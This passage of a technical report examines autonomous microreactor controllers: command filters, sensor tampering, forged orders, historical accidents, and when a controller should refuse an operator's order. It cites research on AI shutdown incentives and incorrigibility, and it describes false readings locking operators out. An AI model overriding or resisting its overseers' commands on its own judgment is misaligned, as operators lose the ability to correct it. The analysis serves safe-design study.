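where r lists the requested setpoints, v the accepted ones, and Q states how much each deviation matters. In a simulated molten-salt loop, the filter adjusted a flow rate and a temperature together and kept two other temperatures within their limits. It continued to do so as the team gradually raised or lowered one limit by 2 °C. Raising this minimum was harder to handle, because a setpoint that had been admissible could suddenly break the limit. The simulation had no chain reaction and no sensor noise.

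The basic formula can fail when limits tighten, because it assumes that keeping the old setpoint is always safe. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out that this assumption may be false after the filter updates its model. Suppose a reactor runs at 90 per cent, the operator asks for 110, and new data show that a worn pump can support only 70. Every k between 0 and 1 gives a setpoint between 90 and 110, so the formula cannot produce 70. The controller needs a separate rule to move the setpoint in the opposite direction from the request.

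None of these filters replaces the protection system. The 2022 reactor study used the filter to keep the plant in an operating range well inside the limits at which the protection system would trip it.

### Dividing authority between learning and physics

In the Argonne design, a person or a planning program proposes a setpoint and a physical limit decides whether to accept it. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, apply this division to a controller that uses machine learning. GURU is a system of cooperating programs that the company MSBAI has developed mainly for aerospace work. For a microreactor of about 100 kilowatts of heat, the team proposes three tiers:

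1. A learned model suggests actions, such as turning a control drum, and ranks them.
2. A second program compares the predictions with the plant's actual behaviour and demotes a suggestion if the error is too large.
3. A simplified physics model, which engineers have checked against detailed calculations, decides whether the action may proceed.

The third tier would calculate about 100 variations of each proposed action before any command reached a motor. If an action broke a limit on reactivity or temperature, the controller would discard it, apply a conventional protective action and alert the human supervisor. The supervisor could intervene or shut the reactor down at any time.

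A high rank in the first tier cannot compensate for a broken limit in the third. Another GURU experiment, with simulated teams of aircraft, lacked this rule. The program penalised close approaches between aircraft, but completing the mission could offset the penalty. After further training, the share of successful simulations rose from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent.

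For the reactor, the team has built only parts of the design.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Planning drum movements with a simplified physics model | Prototype in simulation |
| Detecting unusual readings with a learned model | Prototype, tested on reactor data with artificial disturbances |
| Physics check that can veto a command | Research target |
| Handing control to the human supervisor | Designed, not yet built |

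The planning prototype treats the whole core as having a single temperature. It uses model predictive control, like the ACORN controller, and compares thousands of possible drum movements at each step. The central claim for the reactor design is that an independent physics check would stop a bad proposal. The team has not tested this, and its measured results from aircraft simulation provide little evidence about it.

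Even a finished check would need accurate data on the reactor's current state, because a false starting temperature would make its prediction wrong even if its physics were accurate. The second tier might detect the mismatch, but it works like the residual checks described earlier, so consistent false data could pass it too.

### When the filter relies on a false reading

The reactor is again at 90 per cent power, but this time someone has tampered with the power detector so that it reads 8 points low and shows 82 per cent. The operator orders a rise of 20 points. The filter predicts a final power of 82 + 20 = 102 per cent, which is within the limit, so it sets k to 1 and passes the whole order, and true power rises towards 110 per cent.

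Ordering a fixed power level does not solve the problem. If the operator asks for 110 per cent, the filter correctly reduces the setpoint to 102. But the detector reads low, so when the power loop has moved the rods until the reading is 102 per cent, the true power is 110, the level the filter was meant to prevent.

The Argonne reactor filter depends on the power reading in a similar way. It uses the number of fission products that are about to release delayed neutrons, which no sensor can measure, so it estimates this number from the power measurement alone. A false power reading would therefore distort several of the starting values for its predictions.

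Now suppose the protection system uses its own detectors and trips the reactor at 105 per cent. If power rises by 5 points a minute, it reaches 105 per cent after three minutes. The control system's tampered detector then shows only 97 per cent, but the protection system's detectors show the true value and the reactor trips. The control system cannot stop the trip, because it runs to completion. If both systems used the tampered detector, the reading would never rise above 102 per cent and neither would act.

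The trip limits how far a false reading can raise the reactor's power, but does not correct the reading. If the detector read only 2 points low, true power would settle at 104 per cent, above the filter's limit and below the trip. The designer must ensure that the plant can tolerate power levels between the two. A trip also cuts off the customers' electricity, so it is better for the controller to check the power reading against the heat that the coolant carries away before it accepts an order to raise power.

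### Three kinds of suspicious order

An order may look wrong for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Case | Message authentication | Command filter |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Rejects it, unless the intruder has the key or controls the operator's computer | Passes it if the predicted result is within limits |
| Genuine but mistaken order | Accepts it | Reduces or refuses it only if it would break a limit |
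| Sound order, false readings | Accepts it | May refuse it wrongly |

**A forged order** need not be extreme to cause damage. An intruder could cause the power swings described earlier by ordering 80 per cent power, then 100, then 80 again, and each order would pass both an allowlist and a filter. Authentication is the main defence. If it failed, a limit on the number of power changes per day would reduce the damage.

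Oncken and colleagues describe a real attack in which intruders changed setpoints. In 2024, the intruders gained remote access to the controls of a water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and a tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before the plant switched to manual operation. Oncken and colleagues conclude that similar attacks on a well-designed class 2 or 3 reactor could stop its electricity supply but would not endanger its safety. Recovery would be harder at an unstaffed reactor, which has nobody on site to take over by hand.

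**A genuine but mistaken order** carries a valid signature, so the controller can detect the error only from the order's content. Suppose the operator means to type 100 per cent and types 110. The filter changes this to 102, which is within the limit but still not what the operator wanted. The controller would do better to hold power at 90 per cent, report which limit the order would break, and request a corrected order, since a short delay in raising power does little harm. A mistake within the limits, such as typing 80 instead of 90, would pass unless the controller also compared the order with expected demand.

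**A sound order that looks wrong** is the most difficult case, because a filter with false readings can block a correct order. In the Argonne test, the filter prevented further power reductions to keep the salt above a minimum temperature. If a tampered sensor showed the salt near that minimum, the filter could block a reduction that the operator had ordered for a good reason, such as a report of a failing pump. The designer can avoid this by letting orders that lower power override limits meant only to reduce wear. A manual trip should bypass the filter. An intruder could misuse either exception to cut the power supply, but not to push the reactor above its limits.

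When an operator orders an increase in power, the controller can usually wait while someone checks the readings. A remote operator who sees only the same false data as the controller cannot help much, but an independent source can settle the disagreement, such as the customer's electricity meter, a camera on a mechanical gauge, or a call to someone near the site. The controller should state which readings led it to refuse, so that the operator knows what to check.

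An operator who finds that the readings are false needs a way around the filter, and both Argonne designs let the operator bypass or disable it. At a staffed plant, the bypass can be a key switch in the control room. An unstaffed plant needs either a remote command, which an intruder with the operator's credentials could also send, or a switch on site, which may be a day's journey away.

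## Is it safer to let the controller or the operator decide?

A bypass lets operators overrule the controller when its sensor readings are false, but an intruder can use it too. Whether the reactor is safer with a bypass depends on how likely an intruder is to misuse it, how likely the controller is to act on false readings without one, and how much damage each failure would do.

The main arguments for the controller are speed and attention. In the NAMAC test, an operator would have had less than 45 seconds to act. A controller could act within about a second, and fatigue doesn't affect it. But an operator can use evidence that no model includes, such as a phone call from the site, and may notice that the plant is in a situation its designers never considered.

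Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make the second argument for infrastructure in general. They argue that AI copes well with variation that resembles its training data, but that crises often bring events nobody modelled. They add that people judge worse in a crisis too, because stress narrows their attention. They would therefore keep people out of the loop where they are too slow, on the loop in steady operation, and in the loop for high-consequence steps such as restoring service.

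### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure but then failed to close, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A control room light suggested that the valve was shut, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The plant's owner had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

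About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting water, but the operators cut back the flow to avoid completely filling the pressurizer, a tank connected to the coolant circuit. As the NRC explains, no instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, so the staff judged it by the level in the pressurizer. That level was high because the coolant was boiling and the steam was pushing water into the tank. About half the core melted. The commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but also that their training had left them unprepared.

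A controller would probably have saved the core by refusing to reduce the flow, but not if it had judged the amount of coolant by the pressurizer level, as the staff did. Comparing the coolant's temperature and pressure, both of which the plant measured, would have shown that the water was boiling.

People can also work this out. Devanney's *A Little Background* describes a similar leak in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. After about ten minutes, the shift supervisor realized that boiling could explain a high pressurizer level. After 23 minutes, he learned that pressure was rising in the containment building, concluded that the relief valve was leaking and ordered a second valve closed to stop it. He had more time than the staff at Three Mile Island because his reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent power and produced much less decay heat.

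Many microreactor designs have no pressurizer and no emergency pumps to throttle, so this sequence could not happen in them. But the problem with the valve light could occur in any reactor. A controller makes the same error if it records a drum as closed because it sent the command to close it, so it needs a separate measurement of the drum's position.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They disconnected the emergency core cooling and blocked several automatic trip signals. To keep the reactor running at low power, they also withdrew more control rods than the rules allowed. Seconds after they pressed the shutdown button, power surged and destroyed the reactor.

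A controller that refused to withdraw so many rods would have ended the test. But in 1992, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its first account of the Chernobyl accident and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Boiling in the core raised reactivity instead of lowering it, and the graphite sections of the rods briefly added reactivity at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. The group also found that the plant's procedures had allowed the operators to block some of the signals they did, so a controller that enforced those procedures would have allowed it too.

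Small reactors should not be prone to a power surge like Chernobyl's, because they rely on feedback that lowers power as the core heats up. But pressure to finish a job can arise at any plant, which is a reason not to let a remote operator switch off protections. Chernobyl also shows that engineers must prove a shutdown is safe from every state the plant can reach before they make a controller always obey a shutdown command.

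### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Software called MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's angle to the airflow was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights the one it used gave readings that were far too high. When the pilots raised the nose with their trim switches, MCAS paused for five seconds and then pushed it down again. The crew in Indonesia countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

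Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, points out that the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable because its input was unreliable. He lists several ways automation can fail, including blocking an operator's critical actions and hiding faults in individual components.

The pilots could cut power to the motor that MCAS used. A crew flying the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed did so and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then they were flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. Switching off the automation may therefore not help if the plant has already moved too far from its normal state.

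Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. All three changes would suit a reactor controller. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a reactor with passive cooling can shut down and stay safe, so a similar error in a small reactor would be more likely to cut off a town's electricity than to damage the core.

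### How operators respond to false readings

The Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, studies operators in a simulated control room. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study of an attack on the control of turbine pressure. The attack froze the displayed pressure while the true pressure rose, until safety valves opened and the plant shut down. The operator knew how the reactor normally behaves and noticed that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. The crew reached a safe state using their existing procedures. After hearing that there might have been a cyberattack, they began to doubt other readings too. That doubt would help if those readings were false, but it could also lead a crew to reject true ones.

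A later Halden study tested eight operators individually in four scenarios, with failures that could have been either technical faults or attacks. Before the last two runs, the operators were warned of a possible cyber incident. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports that the warning made no significant difference to how they rated their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation, though a group of eight is too small to show anything but a large effect. Three operators voiced suspicions of an attack, four times in all, always after the warning. In separate interviews, crews from the United States and Sweden said they had no procedures for a cyberattack and would bring the plant to a safe condition, leaving the diagnosis for later.

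In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) gave a two-person crew displays that looked normal while coolant was leaking. Some of the runs recreated the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, and the operators said one scenario reminded them of that accident. The core had enough cooling in every run, partly because the protection system acted automatically. The study had only one crew, so it is weak evidence about operators in general.

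In both the Halden pilot and this study, crews kept the plant safe by following procedures, without first working out which readings were false. This result supports making shutdown easy. Neither study tested a person remotely monitoring 20 reactors, or a controller that refused orders.

Remote monitors may do worse because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students doing a simulated flight task. Students with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events the aid failed to report, while students without one missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65 per cent of the time, although accurate instruments contradicted it. If a controller asked a remote operator to approve an override, the operator might approve it because the controller had proposed it.

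Supervisors who rarely act may also lose skills. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognizing failed instruments, the latter being the skill a remote reactor operator would need most.

Professionals may be less affected than these results suggest. In realistic nuclear simulations with professional operators, Jamieson and Skraaning found no support for a common model, which predicts that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails. However, those operators worked in control rooms that kept them busy. According to ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new plants may take few manual actions and depend entirely on displays to know the state of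 the plant. *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026), a report from the Swedish regulator SSM, notes that no reliable data yet support the claim that small reactors need fewer operators.

Another option is to let the operator decide and have software monitor the operator for overload. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested such an assistant on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The assistant diagnoses events from 33 plant measurements, simulates the operator's reasoning to estimate workload, and predicts the chance of a human error. If the risk is too high, it can only suggest an action, which a person has to approve. This preserves the operator's authority, but it gives the operator another decision to make when the software predicts that errors are most likely. False measurements could also make the diagnosis wrong.

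### When does the evidence justify an override?

Suppose that an order has a probability p of being harmful. If the controller obeys, the expected loss is p × L(harm). If it refuses, it loses something only when the order was sound, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L(refusal). Refusing is better when

p > L(refusal) / (L(refusal) + L(harm))

If wrongly refusing an order carries a loss of 1 and obeying a harmful one carries a loss of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes with the order. The losses are illustrative.

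| Order | Loss if wrongly refused | Loss if wrongly obeyed | Refuse if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise power | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Shut down, customers have backup power | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Shut down, midwinter, no backup | 100 | 20 | 83% |

The controller should refuse an order to raise power on fairly slight evidence that the order is harmful, but it should refuse an order to shut down only if the harm is almost certain. These thresholds depend on the losses from wrongly obeying or refusing each order. Nobody can measure those losses precisely, so someone has to choose values for them before the reactor starts.

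A single alarm from the detector in the earlier false-alarm example means a 0.09 per cent chance of an attack. Even if every attack made the order harmful, that would be too little to justify refusing to raise power. An alarm is 93 times as likely during an attack as in normal operation, so a second, independent alarm of the same strength multiplies the odds by another 93:

0.00001 × 93 × 93 ≈ 0.086

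These odds correspond to a probability of about 8 per cent, well above the threshold of 1 per cent. But at that probability, refusing is better only if the possible harm is more than about 12 times the loss from a wrong refusal.

The controller can also pause for an independent check. Suppose that a short delay counts as a loss of 0.05 on the same scale and the check always reveals the truth. Pausing is then better than obeying once p exceeds 0.05 per cent, so a single alarm justifies a phone call even though it doesn't justify a refusal. Refusing is better than pausing only if p exceeds 95 per cent. The check will sometimes be wrong or unavailable, which narrows the range of p over which pausing is best. Pausing also helps little when an accident leaves less than a minute to act.

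### Why two alarms may be worth little more than one

The figure of 8 per cent holds only if the two detectors raise false alarms independently. If both use the same thermometer, or both were trained on normal data from the same simulator, one unusual manoeuvre can set off both. Suppose that whenever the first detector raises a false alarm, the second does so half the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.93/0.5, or about 1.9, which brings the probability to 0.17 per cent. The probability reaches the 1 per cent threshold only if the second detector also raises a false alarm in no more than about 9 per cent of the cases where the first one does.

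A stealthy attack undermines the calculation in a different way, because the intruder chooses data that satisfy both detectors. If each detector independently missed 7 per cent of attacks, silence from both would make an attack about 200 times less likely than before. But when the data have been prepared to pass both, their silence is no evidence against an attack. A controller that assumes independence would then greatly overestimate the probability that its readings are genuine.

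An intruder can also set off alarms on purpose. Two alarms may then correctly indicate tampering even though the operator's order is sound. The decision rule needs the probability that the order is harmful, which can be much lower than the probability of an attack. If the controller treats these probabilities as the same, anyone who can trigger its alarms can make it refuse the operator's orders.

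### What theories of obedience assume

AI researchers have studied the general question of when a machine should defer to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can take an action of uncertain value U, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Switching off is worth 0. If the human knows U and stops only harmful actions, waiting is worth

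E[max(U, 0)]

the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This is never less than the robot can expect from acting or switching off by itself, so it has no reason to prevent the human from stopping it.

Suppose a controller is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Acting is worth −5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the operator to decide is worth 5 if the operator always chooses correctly. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 15e, so it is worse than switching off once e exceeds one-third. An intruder who controls the operator's display could push e close to 1. Waiting would then be worth about −10, which is worse than acting without asking.

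*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot can do better by working out what its owner wants than by following every order literally. But the robot does worse if its model leaves out something the owner cares about or is wrong about how often the owner makes mistakes. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

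In both theories, the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. A reactor controller and its operator largely share the same aims of keeping the fuel intact and supplying electricity. The controller is instead uncertain about the state of the plant and about who sent the order. Neither theory includes false sensor readings or forged commands. An order from a trusted operator is evidence about the state of the plant, but the same order from an intruder may be evidence of the opposite.

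In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Carey shows that a mistake in a robot's model can remove its incentive to accept a shutdown. He recommends designs in which shutdown depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified component working correctly. Reactors already have something close to this, a manual trip that does not pass through the controller.

### How false readings can lock out the operator

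The main objection to an override is that anyone who falsifies the sensor readings can use it against the operator. Suppose false readings show an overheating core, and the controller shuts the reactor down. The operator phones someone at the site, who reads a mechanical gauge and finds the temperature normal. The operator orders a restart, but the controller still receives the false readings and blocks the command, even though the operator knows the temperature is normal.

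Keeping a person in charge doesn't prevent deception either. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. By this definition, an operator with false readings has already lost control, even if the reactor carries out every command. That operator could regain control by making one phone call, whereas the operator in the example made the call and was still locked out. Thapa and colleagues ask whether people, AI or adversaries determine the outcome when a system is compromised. In the example, the adversary determines it by triggering the controller's own rules.

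One reply is that the controller may refuse to raise power but must never refuse a shutdown. An intruder who falsified the sensors could then keep power low, but could not stop the operator from shutting the reactor down. The thresholds in the table above support the same division. It has several weaknesses:

- A forged shutdown order still works. The attack in the Halden pilot ended in a shutdown anyway, so this rule would not have kept the electricity on.
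- Restarting means raising power. False readings can therefore keep a reactor off for as long as they last, unless someone on site can bypass the controller.
- At Three Mile Island, the reactor had already shut down. The order that did the damage was the one to reduce cooling, which the rule doesn't cover.
- More cooling is not always safer. In a water-cooled reactor, a sudden flow of cold water can raise reactivity or damage a hot vessel.

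The rule needs more categories to deal with these cases. The following table gives one possible division for a reactor with passive cooling.

| Order | May the controller refuse? | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise power or restart | Yes, until someone confirms the readings independently | Keep the reactor off with false readings |
| Lower power or shut down | No | Cut the supply with a forged order |
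| Reduce cooling | Yes, while the core may need it | Keep equipment running unnecessarily |
| Switch off a protection | Yes, if the order comes from a remote site | Delay maintenance until someone arrives |

With these rules, an intruder who either falsifies the sensor readings or forges operator commands could still cause a long power cut, but would find it much harder to overheat the core. An intruder who did both could make a dangerous increase in power look harmless, so the protection system would still need its own sensors. The rules suit a reactor that cools itself after shutdown better than one that needs pumps, because a reactor with pumps may depend on correct cooling decisions for hours after it shuts down.

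The rules should also limit how often the controller can repeat an override. If an operator reverses an override after an independent check, the controller should not repeat it a few seconds later based on the same sensor, as MCAS did. At an unstaffed reactor, this rule requires proof that the check took place. A second person with separate credentials and a separate source of information could confirm it.

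### The same mistake in every reactor

A fleet of factory-built reactors would probably run the same software, so an error in the override rules would be present in every controller. Thapa and colleagues describe the same risk for AI in infrastructure generally, where organizations that seem independent may share a model, a supplier or an update channel. A corrupted update could make every controller in a fleet refuse sound operator commands at the same time.

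Wrongful shutdowns do far more harm when they share a cause, even if the average number is the same. Suppose each of 100 reactors wrongly shuts itself down once every ten years on average. If the errors are independent, the owner has about ten shutdowns a year and can send a crew to each. If they share a cause, all 100 reactors may shut down on the same day. With five crews and two days for each visit, the last site would wait 40 days for electricity.

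After the second 737 MAX crash, authorities around the world grounded the fleet, and the US ban lasted 20 months. Airlines could use other aircraft, but a remote town may have no other power station, so a regulator who discovered a dangerous fault in a reactor fleet would find it much harder to decide whether to shut the reactors down.

Human operators can share faults too. The supervisor at Davis-Besse had learned that a high pressurizer level ruled out boiling in the core, and the staff at Three Mile Island relied on much the same belief. But people with the same training may still reach different conclusions, as the Davis-Besse supervisor did, while identical programs given identical inputs will normally produce the same result.

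The owner can reduce this risk by updating a few reactors and waiting before updating the rest. Controllers from different suppliers would make a shared error less likely, but they would cost more and give engineers more software to verify. A protection system that doesn't share the controller's software, sensors or updates matters more, because it limits what a faulty controller can do in any reactor.

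### Who answers for an override?

If a controller refuses an order and harm follows, several parties may have contributed. The designer wrote the rule, the owner chose the losses used to set its threshold, a supplier may have trained the model, and the operator gave the order. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to machines blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. Thapa and colleagues say that unclear responsibility between vendor and operator can delay the response to a failure.

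Nuclear liability law in many countries makes the company that operates a plant pay for damage outside it, no matter who made the mistake. This helps victims get compensation, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the error. The law can also give the vendor, who knows the software best, less reason to correct a weak override rule.

People with limited control over an automated system may also be blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses Three Mile Island as one example. A remote operator monitoring many reactors would be in a similar position. An operator who expects to be blamed whenever they bypass the controller will hesitate to do so, even when the controller is wrong.

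The owner can settle part of this in advance by naming who approves the override rules and who may suspend them. The controller should also record each order, the readings it received, the effect it predicted and the rule it applied, so that investigators can tell whether the rule, the readings or the order was at fault. The record should be stored where neither the operator nor the vendor can change it, since both would have an interest in its contents.

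## What do regulators allow?

Nuclear law mostly regulates the people who run a reactor and rarely addresses controllers that act by themselves. In the United States, the traditional rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor runs. Newer rules, in force since April 2026, let a developer justify a different arrangement, and a proposal for microreactors would go further. These rules cover staffing in much more detail than learning systems or software that rejects an operator's command.

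### A licensed operator at the controls

Most US reactor licences fall under Part 50 or Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.54 lists conditions that apply to them. Four matter most here:

- Only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects reactivity or power. Trainees may do so under supervision.
- A licensed operator must be present at the controls at all times during operation.
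- Anyone who uses other equipment that may affect reactivity or power needs that operator's knowledge and consent.
- A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site on every shift.

Staffing four posts takes about 20 employees, at five per post. A reactor would need to produce about 13 megawatts of electricity for 20 people to meet the target of 1.5 staff per megawatt, and those 20 would use up the whole target, leaving nobody for maintenance or security.

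Section 50.54 allows a control system to move the rods automatically while an operator watches. According to the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), it does not permit load following, in which the plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals. A reactor that adjusted itself to a town's demand would therefore break the rule even with a full crew.

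A developer can request an exemption but must show that it is lawful, poses no undue risk and is justified by special circumstances. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) notes that the staffing approaches the NRC had considered for small and multi-reactor plants would all need exemptions under Parts 50 and 52.

### What Part 53 changes

Part 53 is a set of licensing rules that developers may choose instead of Parts 50 and 52. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum (2026). Part 53 allows a developer to base the number of licensed operators on an analysis of the plant.

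Part 53 also creates the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", which the law firm Perkins Coie describes as a plant whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. "Generally licensed reactor operators" may run such a plant. A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so these operators don't apply to the NRC individually. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), this reduces the need to license operators for a specific site.

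A plant can be self-reliant without being autonomous, because the test concerns what happens in an accident. A reactor that cools itself passively could qualify even if people make every routine adjustment. Having a very capable controller would not qualify a reactor whose safety case relied on someone opening a valve. Part 53 therefore rewards passive safety more directly than advanced control software.

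### The microreactor proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. To qualify, a reactor must contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and an accident must not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026).

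The proposal divides these reactors into two classes. A plant is "operator-dependent" if it needs operator actions to stay within the dose limit, and its operators need individual licences. A plant that needs no such actions is "operator-independent" and may use generally licensed operators. Their employer would train them, test them with NRC-approved examinations, and report their names once a year. They would not need the medical examination that individually licensed operators must pass, because the NRC does not expect them to have a role in safety functions.

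According to an NRC summary, Part 57 would let applicants include features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Other rules in the proposal would make little sense if such operation were not allowed. Unstaffed sites that use more highly enriched fuel would need a physical inventory of nuclear material at least every six months instead of every twelve. The proposal would also extend drug-testing and fatigue rules to people who operate a reactor from a remote control station, although some low-risk plants could write their own programmes.

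Several duties would still tie the reactor to a human operator:

- Only licensed people could operate the controls.
- The developer would have to support its staffing plan with human-factors analysis and obtain the NRC's approval. Any later change would need a licence amendment.
- Operators would need enough information to evaluate the plant's condition in an emergency, and the ability to start a manual shutdown immediately.
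- Load following would be legal if the plant had suitable safeguards. These could be automatic controls, automatic protection, or a qualified person who watched continuously and could intervene at once.

The shutdown duty is hard to meet at an empty site because an operator elsewhere needs a link into the plant to order an immediate manual shutdown. Oncken and colleagues considered remote control of the protection system likely infeasible under current rules. A developer might instead send the shutdown order through the control system, but the order would then depend on the equipment that an intruder is most likely to have compromised. The scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, in which shutdown is the only remote command, is closest to what the proposal describes.

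POWER Magazine reports that Part 57 could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. The developer would have to justify the fleet's size, such as the 20 reactors per monitor in the earlier cost model, with a human-factors analysis.

### Which rules are final?

| Rule | Status | Effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.54 | In force | Requires operators at the controls and on site |
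| Part 53 | In force since 29 April 2026 | Allows staffing based on analysis |
| Use of Energy and War Department reactor authorizations | Final; takes effect 30 days after publication | None directly |
| Part 57 | Proposed in May 2026 | Would allow staffing based on analysis, with remote operation in view |
| Wider licensing overhaul | Proposed in July 2026 | None unless the NRC adopts it |

An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final version of Part 57, the NRC's microreactor rule. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls a different rule the first major reactor change completed under that order, so Part 57 was still a proposal when the NRC approved that rule. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) covers two NRC notices published on the day of the deadline, neither of which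 was Part 57. A developer should therefore not count on Part 57 until a final text appears. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* lists the rule's assumptions about remote and autonomous operation among the points that will decide whether it works.

The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend eight parts of the regulations, including Parts 50, 52 and 53. It is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). POWER Magazine reports that one aim is to bring the older rules into line with Part 53, and that the NRC's chairman wants to finish it quickly. Because the changes are only proposed, section 50.54 still applies, and a plant licensed under Part 50 still needs its operators.

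The final rule on reactor authorizations lets developers use analyses and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized. If one of those reactors ran unattended for a year, its records could support an application for a commercial version. The applicant would still have to meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards.

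### When a data link becomes nuclear equipment

Section 73.54 of 10 CFR requires a nuclear power plant to protect its digital systems against cyberattack. The licensee must provide "high assurance" of protection for computers, communication systems and networks associated with any of four functions:

1. safety, including equipment that is important to safety without being part of the protection system
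2. physical security
3. emergency preparedness, including communication with people off site
4. support for the other three, if a compromised support system could harm them.

The licensee first analyses its digital equipment to identify the items that fall into these groups. NRC guidance calls each one a critical digital asset. The licensee must then protect the integrity of each asset's data and software, keep the asset available, and be able to detect, respond to and recover from an attack.

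The groups depend on function, regardless of location. A false result from a computer that calculates rod movements can change reactivity whether the computer is in the control room or in another state. Any device that carries the result to the plant can do the same if it corrupts the result. The remote computer, the communication path and the equipment that supports them can therefore come under the rule. Keeping the controller on site and only sending out copies of its data avoids most of this, because a corrupted copy cannot move a rod.

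In 2010 the Commission also decided that the rule covers some equipment outside the nuclear part of the plant, such as turbine controls that could cause an unplanned shutdown. A developer therefore cannot exclude a remote link from the rule simply because misusing it would not damage the core.

The NRC's main guide to the rule restricts incoming commands further. It describes five security levels, from 0 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and allows data to flow only outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. This conflicts with remote setpoint orders, which have to travel inward. The guide isn't law, so a developer may propose another method, but must convince the NRC that it gives equivalent protection.

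Part 57 would offer an alternative in a new section, 73.110, which would base protection on the possible consequences of an attack. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* lists the same section among the changes made with Part 53, but the May proposal describes it as new. A consequence-based rule should reduce costs for a reactor that cannot release much radiation. But if the rule counts only radiological consequences, it will give the developer little reason to prevent forged signals from causing a shutdown that leaves a town without heat.

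### What regulators have written about AI

In October 2024 the NRC released *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, a review by the Southwest Research Institute of places where the NRC's regulatory guides did not fit AI. Some guides assume that a person performs a task, and others describe testing or training in terms that suit conventional software. These gaps do not prohibit AI, but they leave an applicant without an agreed way to show that an AI system is acceptable, so the NRC's staff would have to judge each case separately.

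Kim and colleagues suggest that NRC staff might ask an applicant to explain who or what performs each task at each level of automation, and to define exactly which situations require a human. In their example, a security robot finds an unlocked equipment cabinet. Even at the highest level of autonomy, the robot may only lock the door, and a person must perform any task involving a critical digital asset inside. This is an illustration by staff, not a rule, but it is far more cautious than letting a learned controller move control drums.

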